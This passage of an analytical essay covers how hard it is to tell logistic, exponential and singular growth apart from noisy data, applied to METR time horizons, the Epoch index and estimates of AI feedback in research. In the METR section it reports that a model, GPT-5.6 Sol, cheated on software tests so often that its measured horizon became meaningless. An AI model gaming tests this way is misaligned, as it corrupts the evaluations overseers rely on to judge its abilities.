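| Singular, p = 1.1 | 2.52 | 7 | 79 | 2.3 billion (infinite in year 113) |

For the first 20 years, the highest and lowest of these curves never differ by more than about 8%.

Even perfect early data cannot reveal the ceiling if nobody knows how the mechanism that slows growth works. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a mechanism that has no effect until growth reaches half the ceiling. Up to that point the curve is exactly exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements would not reveal the ceiling. The paper also compares two simulated epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large one. In one, most of the large group was immune; in the other, none of it was, but its members took ten days to become infectious. The case counts were indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverged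 widely.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs to see

If growth is logistic, three exact, evenly spaced measurements determine the whole curve, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out. The next table shows what happens if the middle measurement is off by 1%. The true ceiling is 100 and the first measurement is 1.

| Last measurement | Estimated ceiling if the middle value is 1% too high | Estimated ceiling if it is 1% too low |
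|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | none |
| 10 | 73 | 165 |
| 25 | 92 | 110 |
| 50 | 97 | 103 |

Modis and Alain Debecker studied the same problem on a much larger scale in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994). They used a computer to generate points along known S-curves, add random errors, and fit new curves to the points to see how closely they matched the originals, as Modis recounts in a book excerpted in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021). They made about 35,000 fits, varying the size of the errors and the share of the curve that the points covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20% in nine cases out of ten. The margin of error grows when the data cover less of the curve or the points are less accurate.

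The rule is useful when a forecaster can count a product's market. But a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't know whether the data cover half of the curve. The simulated data were also generated from a logistic curve, so the rule leaves out the risk that the real process follows some other curve. The last census Pearl and Reed used came just before the midpoint of their fitted curve. For their ceiling of 197 million, the rule would give a range of roughly 160 to 240 million, but the 2000 census counted 281 million Americans.

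The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as possible. To compensate, he makes several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, ten years later his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low, though, as he notes, this is within the expected error.

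According to Sandberg and colleagues, fits to early data tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the present level. They recommend treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the brake takes hold early and then eases. Since the 1950s, forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, but production kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but there had been at least ten times as many cases by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

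A logistic curve can fit early data closely and still give unreliable forecasts. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French case counts from March 2020. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was above 0.99 in every fit, yet the forecasts changed greatly with the last few days of data. People who expect a plateau can therefore find one in many series that have hardly begun to slow, while a curve still far below its ceiling can just as easily mislead people who expect no plateau.

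### Which errors count, and how many parameters

Which curve fits best depends partly on how one measures the distance between curve and data. The usual method minimizes the sum of the squared errors. If a series rises from 1 to 1,000, a 10% error at the end then counts a million times as much as a 10% error at the start, so the latest points largely determine the fit. Fitting the logarithms instead gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

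A logistic curve fitted to the seven yearly values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 50 levels off at about 90, but one fitted to their logarithms levels off at about 160. The first fit has to match the final 50 closely, so the slowdown in the last year strongly affects where it levels off. The second fit gives that year the same weight as each of the other six.

Whether to fit the values or their logarithms depends on the error in the data. Fitting the values is right if the count is always off by about five units, and fitting the logarithms is right if it is always off by about 5%. Debecker and Modis avoided the choice by dividing each point's distance from the curve by its expected error. The expected error is known in a simulation, but in practice, Modis admits, one can make only rough estimates of it. When he updated his curve for AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, he found that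 the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

A curve with more adjustable parameters also fits the data at least as well as any simpler curve it includes as a special case. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic can never fit the same data worse than the best exponential. A power law with a free growth exponent p likewise always fits at least as well as one with p fixed at 1, which is exponential growth. Random errors will produce an estimated ceiling or an exponent above 1 even if the true growth is exponential, so neither is evidence of logistic or explosive growth unless it improves the fit by more than random errors alone would.

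### The scale on which one measures

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can be linear or exponential, depending on the scale used to measure it. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 40 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by 26% a year.

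A change of scale can even produce a singularity. Suppose that an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and this share falls by two percentage points a year. The average number of tasks per failure is then 10, 12.5, 17, 25 and 50 in successive years, and after five years it is infinite. These numbers lie on a hyperbola, with p equal to 2, although the failure rate fell along a straight line. Engineers often measure reliability this way, as the mean time between failures. Ord points out that an infinite value would not be mysterious, since it only means that reliability has reached 100%.

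He also shows that some changes of scale don't affect whether growth is singular. If a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, its logarithm does so at the same date, so one can test for singular growth in either Elo points or odds. The test fails when one measure has an upper limit and the other doesn't, as with reliability and the time between failures.

Most AI tests report the percentage of tasks solved, which has such a limit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses a common statistical model of test results, in which the logarithm of the odds of success is proportional to the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. The table applies this model to a test whose tasks are all equally difficult. In the upper row, ability rises by the same amount every year, and in the lower row, the yearly increase grows.

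| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains in ability | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Accelerating gains | 5% | 6% | 12% | 32% | 73% | 96% | 99.8% |

Both rows trace an S-curve, and the one with accelerating ability flattens more abruptly. A score that approaches 100% has to flatten, however the underlying ability changes. For detergents, the 100% cap was a fact about the market, but here it only reflects which tasks the test contains.

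Fisher and Pry's logarithmic scale would turn the upper row back into a straight line. But close to 100%, a system's position on this scale depends on very few tasks. A system that solves 99 tasks out of 100 instead of 98 roughly doubles its odds of success by solving one more task. A plateau at 70% would be better evidence that ability has stopped rising, provided the remaining tasks have correct solutions that the test accepts.

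### Forecasting data that the model has not seen

Hindcasting is a better test of competing curves than closeness of fit. Forecasters hide the later part of a record, fit each curve to the earlier part and compare its forecasts with the hidden data. This removes the unfair advantage of extra parameters, because a curve that has been fitted to the noise in the early data will usually forecast worse.

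Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested cost forecasts for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors. They had between 10 and 39 years of data on each technology's production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For successive past dates, they fitted six proposed laws to all the data before that date and forecast the later costs. They scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, so forecasting twice the actual cost was as bad as forecasting half of it.

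| Law | What the cost falls with | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Wright, lagged | cumulative production, with a one-year lag | similar to Wright |
| Moore | time, at a constant rate | close to Wright, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | annual production | worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | cumulative and annual production | worse at long range |
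| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | large, erratic errors |

The law named after Nordhaus fitted the early data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They suspect that an extra parameter also worsened the forecasts from the law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen.

The forecasts were useful but far from precise. Based on data up to 2009, Moore's law predicted that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error is a factor of two after about one decade and a factor of five after about two decades.

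Unlike Moore's law, Wright's law contains a feedback loop, since cheaper products sell better and further production makes them cheaper still. The two laws nevertheless forecast about equally well because, as the economist Devendra Sahal had noted earlier, they predict the same fall in cost when cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20% and that cumulative production doubles every five years. The cost then falls by 20% every five years, as it would if it depended only on time. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. As long as it does, cost data can't show whether production causes the progress. The forecasts would differ if production stopped, because only Moore's law would then predict further progress.

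*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law badly overestimated or underestimated a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

For the dispute over growth curves, the main weakness of these contests is that they included no logistic or hyperbolic curve. None of the six laws tested has a ceiling, and none becomes infinite at a finite date when production grows exponentially. The results do show that steady exponential progress is a decent forecast for a few decades, and a sceptic who expects every trend to break soon should take that seriously. But the contests required at least ten unbroken years of data, which favours technologies that stayed in production.

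In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) used longer records to examine six trends in data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant growth rate in all six but could not reject super-exponential growth, and they took this as a reason to doubt that the trends could last.

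This is compatible with their 2013 results. A slow rise in the growth rate can be undetectable in 20 years of noisy data and still be obvious over a century. But failing to reject a curve is much weaker than confirming it, since separate eras of exponential growth, each faster than the last, would also shorten doubling times, as in Hanson's account of the world economy. This is a serious alternative because computation passed through several different technologies in that period.

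*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) provides a standard for judging whether a recent acceleration is real. In its model, the cost of a technology changes each year by its usual percentage plus a random shock whose effect persists. Hindcasts for 53 technologies showed that, after rescaling, the forecast errors follow a single distribution at every forecast horizon. A forecaster can therefore calculate how often a run of unusually good years would occur by chance. Anyone who claims that a technology has left its exponential path should have to show a larger deviation than chance would be likely to produce.

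Sometimes the trend does change. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of space launches follows Wright's law closely, but that it has fallen more per doubling of cumulative payload since about 2010. It forecasts a drop from about 3,800 dollars per kilogram today to 300 dollars in 2040, assuming the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year. A forecast made with the same method in 2009 would have predicted slower progress, and the earlier cost data need not have contained any sign of the change.

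### Forecasts that could tell the curves apart

A successful forecast is evidence for a curve only if the rival curves gave different forecasts. Pearl and Reed's logistic and von Foerster's hyperbola both forecast well for years before they failed. In the four-curve example at the start of this section, exponential and singular forecasts made in year 20 for year 25 would differ by only about 7%. By year 40, the exponential differs clearly from both the singular curve and the logistic with a ceiling of 50, but it is still within 4% of the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000. A correct exponential forecast for that year would therefore rule out the low ceiling but not the high one.

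A fair test therefore requires proponents of both curves to publish forecasts in advance, using the same scale and the same measure of error, for a date by which the curves differ by more than the noise. For slow technologies that date may be decades away, too late to be of much use to anyone who has to decide now.

Measuring part of the mechanism separately can make it possible to estimate the ceiling sooner. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and took five noisy measurements before its inflection point. Across 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they estimated the growth rate k from the same data, and 1.04 when they knew k. Individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.19 even when k was known, so knowing one part of the mechanism reduces the bias more than the uncertainty.

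Knowing the ceiling helps more directly. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and if each patient in a fully susceptible, evenly mixing population infects three others, new infections start to decline once two thirds of the population are immune. Direct evidence about a feedback loop comes from changing one part of it and observing the rest. If a government suddenly orders ten times as many aircraft, for reasons unrelated to their price, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall much faster than before, while Moore's law predicts no change in the rate of decline. A few years of such data could show which law fits better, even if decades of smooth growth had not.

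## AI capability trends as a test

The best-known record of AI progress is METR's series of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. Three years later, the best models could do tasks that take a person half a day or more. Unlike the percentage of tasks solved, a time horizon has no built-in maximum, so in principle it can show whether AI capability is levelling off, growing exponentially or growing faster than exponentially.

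### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.

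METR then has each model attempt every task several times and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to

odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are one to one, so the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a task twice as long has half the odds, and the model reaches 80% reliability on tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon. (This is also an S-curve, but it runs over task length instead of calendar time, so it doesn't imply that progress will level off.)

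Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The table's values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the value for Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

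| Model | Released | Horizon, old suite | Horizon, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
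| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The values up to Opus 4.5 predate this correction.

The latest values are very uncertain because the suite has too few hard tasks. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, people have timed only five. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger suite as "nearly saturated". For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its measured horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable.

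### Why the doubling time has become shorter

METR gives the following doubling times, in days.

| Period | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so both trends since 2019 use the old values for those years. The time horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 a year if it doubles every 196 days, and by a factor of 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

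If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is super-exponential. But a line that became steeper only once, in 2024, would produce the same table. One plausible cause of such a change is that developers have spent much more on reinforcement learning since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of the computing budget. Developers can keep multiplying this spending quickly only while it is a small part of the budget.

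The speed-up could also be partly an artefact. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The change of tasks can't explain the whole speed-up, because the doubling time also shortens on the old suite. But on that suite, the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run value of 196. The speed-up since 2024 looks more striking, but anyone who picks a starting date after seeing a noisy series can find a faster-than-average stretch.

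Later measurements don't settle the matter. The next table extends each trend from GPT-5's 214 minutes to six months later, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

| Trend after GPT-5 | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.8 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 9.4 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 15 hours |
| First doubling in 89 days, each later one 10% shorter | 16 hours |

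METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours contains all four. Lee concludes that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

### A logistic curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau is about as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all measured on the old suite. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, a typical miss of about 5 minutes, compared with 340, or about 18 minutes, for METR's exponential.

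This comparison gives the logistic curve an advantage, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They judged both curves on the data used to fit them, which helps the logistic because it has an extra parameter. They also fitted the logistic by minimising squared errors in minutes, which depend almost entirely on the last few models, whereas METR had minimised errors in the logarithm.

A logistic curve's proportional growth rate at its inflection point is half its initial value. Horizons on the old suite rose by 47% between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. A logistic with its inflection in June must therefore have doubled about every 100 days in its early years, about twice as fast as the horizons actually grew. Extended back to March 2023, the curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than a minute instead of more than five. That difference hardly affects the mean squared error in minutes,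 but it would be obvious on METR's logarithmic plot.

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but it can be estimated from the inflection point, where a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling. The nearest models before and after that point are o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109 minutes, so the curve must have passed through about 100 minutes in June 2025. That puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit, had already reached 173 minutes, so on this curve growth was nearly over.

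Anthropic released Opus 4.5 a few days after that model, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same older suite. METR added this estimate to its tracker in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues' preprint appeared. The estimate is well above the ceiling, but its confidence interval (110 to 1,268 minutes) is too wide for this result alone to refute the curve.

METR measured later models only on the new suite, so the ceiling needs adjusting before they can be compared with it. Even if the new tasks raised every horizon by 55%, as they did for GPT-5, the ceiling would be only about five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, and its interval begins at about five hours. Mythos Preview's horizon, at 16 hours or more, is at least three times the adjusted ceiling. The simple fit therefore failed as a forecast within months, although a logistic curve with a much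 higher ceiling could still be right. METR doesn't fit logistic curves, because the ceiling is too uncertain while growth shows no sign of slowing.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which the failure of the simple fit does not refute. In this model, the time horizon is the product of two components:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

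The fit gives separate S-curves to a model's base capability, which is what it can do without extended reasoning, and to the capability that reasoning adds. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its own in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless something new replaced reasoning.

Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then more slowly, and finally levels off. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If two factors each grow by 50% a year, compounding continuously, the product grows by 100%, and when one factor stops growing, the product's growth falls to 50%. In this simplified version, the product's growth rate can only fall, because the growth rate of every logistic curve falls from the start. In the fitted model, growth can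 also speed up for a time because of the 1 in the formula. While reasoning is weak, the 1 outweighs it, so improvements in reasoning barely affect the horizon. Their effect increases as reasoning grows relative to the 1.

The two-part model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it. Continuing at that trend's pace from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of about six and a half hours on that date. Opus 4.6 had probably passed this level in February, even allowing for the new tasks, so both the model and the trend were probably too low before they diverged.

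The plateau remains untested. At its inflection point, the reasoning component has reached half its ceiling, so from June 2026 onwards it can at most double the horizon. This suggests a plateau at around 12 hours, or somewhat more if the base component still has room to grow. Mythos Preview is already above 12 hours, but the change of task suite could explain the difference. Models released after July 2026 would provide a fairer test, if METR had enough long tasks to measure them.

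Ge and colleagues present their work as an alternative worth considering rather than a rigorous forecast, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their most useful point is that the long trend may depend on new breakthroughs arriving in time, much as continued growth in Meyer and Ausubel's model depends on successively higher ceilings.

### What the reanalysis of October 2026 changes

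METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's data on 26 AI systems. The relationship was close to a straight line overall but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

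The revised horizons better predict success on tasks held out of the fit. The largest changes are for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. When they shifted and stretched this ability scale to match METR's logarithmic plot, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons (R² was 0.996). Shifting and stretching a scale can't bend a straight line, so a speed-up in METR's series is also a speed-up in ability on this scale. The flat stretch, which the best models crossed in 2023 and 2024, therefore doesn't seem to have produced the apparent speed-up.

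The reanalysis therefore changes what a horizon of a few minutes means, but not the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian state that they don't challenge the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty may change for tasks longer than those in the current suite, which go up to about 30 hours. For example, if year-long tasks were hardly more difficult than week-long ones, a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon from a week to a year.

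### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 890 days in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than two and a half years. This is singular growth with an exponent p of about 1.15.

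An infinite time horizon is more plausible than an infinite population. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so going from one year to two may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. An AI that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon with finite ability, just as a machine that never fails has an infinite time between failures. The time horizon could therefore reach infinity at a finite date even if ability grew steadily and AI did not contribute to AI research.

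This is a good reason to take the assumption seriously, but there is little direct evidence for it. METR found that a hyperbola fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much worse than an exponential did. That comparison leaves out the later models that made the trend look steeper, but the two curves would be hard to tell apart even with newer data. After one year, the horizon would grow 17-fold if it doubled every 89 days, and 33-fold if the doubling time shortened as assumed. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times its lower end, so the suite could not reliably detect a twofold difference. After two years, the increases would be about 300-fold and 90,000-fold, a difference that even a poor measurement could detect.

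The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts extrapolate from tidy test tasks. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI on their own research work. By his calculation, the systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario more than 100 times as long as in real work. (Naam notes that the authors of *AI 2027* had expected a considerable gap and have since updated their forecasts.)

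A constant gap would only delay the forecast, since a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings. Naam also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend implied, which matters more for the shape of the curve. But four months is short, and the researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over harder and vaguer work as the models improve, measured success can stagnate while ability rises.

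### A broader index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it uses a statistical model similar to theirs but doesn't convert ability into human time. The index therefore doesn't depend on a handful of very long tasks, which makes it a partial check on METR's series.

Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index thus also shows a speed-up in 2024, followed by steady growth.

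Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% reliability, so 15 points a year means a doubling about every four months. If each doubling since April 2024 had taken 10% less time than the last, the index would have been rising by about 55 points a year by September 2026. The steady rise is strong evidence against an acceleration of that size, provided the rule of thumb still holds for the newest models. If each doubling had taken only 3% less time, the index would have been rising by about 19 points a year, which would be much harder to distinguish from a constant rate.

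Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to a METR estimate reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The estimate also includes unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that the index jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

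These results don't necessarily contradict Epoch's. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, which a company can do without speeding up the frontier. But if Anthropic's unreleased models are well ahead of its public ones, an index of public models would show a new acceleration only after a delay.

### Counting AI systems instead

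In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of data and make the most pessimistic forecast for growth. They counted notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI development. The current wave reaches its midpoint around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040, unless a fundamental breakthrough starts another. A second data set of AI papers gave similar dates. Jin and colleagues conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

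These counts measure how active the field is, not how capable its systems are. The number of notable systems released each year could fall even while each one was a larger advance than the last.

The paper's own data and curves also give the forecast only weak support. The data end in 2023, before the estimated midpoint, so Jin and colleagues never observed the slowdown they predict. They also fitted separate curves to academic, industrial and joint systems. These three curves add up to about 770 systems in 2023, almost exactly the figure on the curve for all systems, but they level off at a combined total of about 1,250, compared with about 1,740 for the curve for all systems. The same method applied to nearly the same systems gives ceilings that differ by almost 40%.

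Jin and colleagues compared their model, a sum of logistic curves, with several others. It clearly outperformed a single logistic and an exponential, but it barely beat the runner-up, a log-periodic power law, which accelerates in waves towards a critical date. On a standard measure that penalises additional parameters, the two scored 168.55 and 168.88 for all systems. The sum of logistics had a smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%, but with scores this close, the comparison is not strong evidence against accelerating growth.

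### Why none of these trends isolates feedback

Exponential growth that sped up around 2024 best fits both METR's time horizons and Epoch's index. Neither shows a ceiling close to the level of early 2026. But a ceiling ten times as high as today's horizon would not show up in METR's data, because it would lengthen the doubling time only from 89 days to 99.

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show what caused the growth. Companies rapidly increased their spending on chips, data and staff while the models improved. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both can be true, because money also pays for experiments, data and researchers.

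Suppose a technology's capability doubles 1.5 times whenever effective research input doubles. If companies double their spending every six months and AI contributes nothing to research, capability doubles every four months. If they double spending once a year, but AI also doubles what each dollar of research achieves every year, effective research input still doubles every six months. The two capability curves are identical, although only the second involves feedback.

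The two cases would diverge if spending stopped growing. Progress would begin to slow at once in the first case, but in the second it could continue as long as AI kept making research more productive. To measure the feedback, researchers therefore need separate data on spending, computing power and the work that AI does.

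## How strong the loop in AI research is now

The Xerox 914, introduced in 1959, was the first fully automatic copier for plain paper. According to Pings, in *February 28 Marks a Date of Distinction in Xerox History*, even a child could operate it. Engineers working on later copiers could use it to copy their drawings and memos, so it may have helped a little to improve copiers. But this could happen only once, because when copying a page already takes seconds, a faster copier saves the engineers almost no more time.

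Computers that help design chips have formed a more durable loop. Each generation of chips has more transistors than the last, so engineers need more computing power to design it, and the previous generation supplies that power. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes judging the strength of this loop by how much longer the next generation of chips would take if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. It also considers how much sooner that generation would arrive if they had computers from 2018 (then still in the future), sealed so that the engineers gained speed but no knowledge of later designs. The author did not work at Intel and could not answer either question.

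The strength of such a loop is its loop gain, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement leads to. With a gain of 0.5, one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, and the feedback dies out as the total approaches two units. With a gain above 1, each round is larger than the last, and progress accelerates even if nobody adds people, money or machines. The copier's gain was probably close to zero. The gain for chips was evidently below 1, since the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up a steady pace.

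### Definitions of self-improvement

People who discuss whether AI has begun to improve itself often mean different things. According to METR, some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself without people. It began long ago by the first definition but has not begun by the last. Cunningham (2026) traces how the vocabulary grew in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* and finds that most terms were coined once and never used again.

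*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by METR's Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, therefore examines the narrower question of whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration. In such an acceleration, the growth rate of AI capability rises as AI improves, even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite at a finite date. A self-sustaining acceleration can be temporary, and full automation of research doesn't guarantee one.

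The paper starts with Jones's equation, in which people improve algorithms, and then adds the core loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps to improve algorithms. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, and multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up research on algorithms by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 0.6, so a weak link can cancel out a strong one. Later versions of the model add bottlenecks and the money that AI earns for its developers.

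### How one point of capability could pay for the next

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three factors exceeds 1:

loop gain = return to research × research effort gained per point × points gained per unit of efficiency

The return to research is r in Jones's equation. The paper sets r to 1 because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while the number of staff and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. The last factor is about 6.5, because models trained with 2.7 times as much computation (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) score about 6.5 points higher. The paper assumes that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises scores by the same amount.

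Nobody has measured the middle factor directly, but given the other two, it must be about 0.15 (1/6.5) for the loop gain to reach 1. Suppose that a new model scores one point more than its predecessor and raises research effort by 15%. Algorithms then eventually become about 15% more efficient than they would otherwise have been, which adds 6.5 × 0.15 points, or about one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

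To estimate the actual value, the paper goes back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading this gain over 16 points gives

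ln(4)/16 = 0.087

This is about 9% per point, compared with the 15% needed. The loop gain is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, so the paper concludes that feedback is not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

A loop gain of 0.56 would still have a large effect. Each initial point would lead to another 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total approaching 2.3. If companies kept adding staff and computers at the usual rate, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help. It would then hold that pace instead of continuing to accelerate on its own.

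### What would change the answer

The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Loop gain | Eventual pace compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| Staff account for only a third of research effort | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
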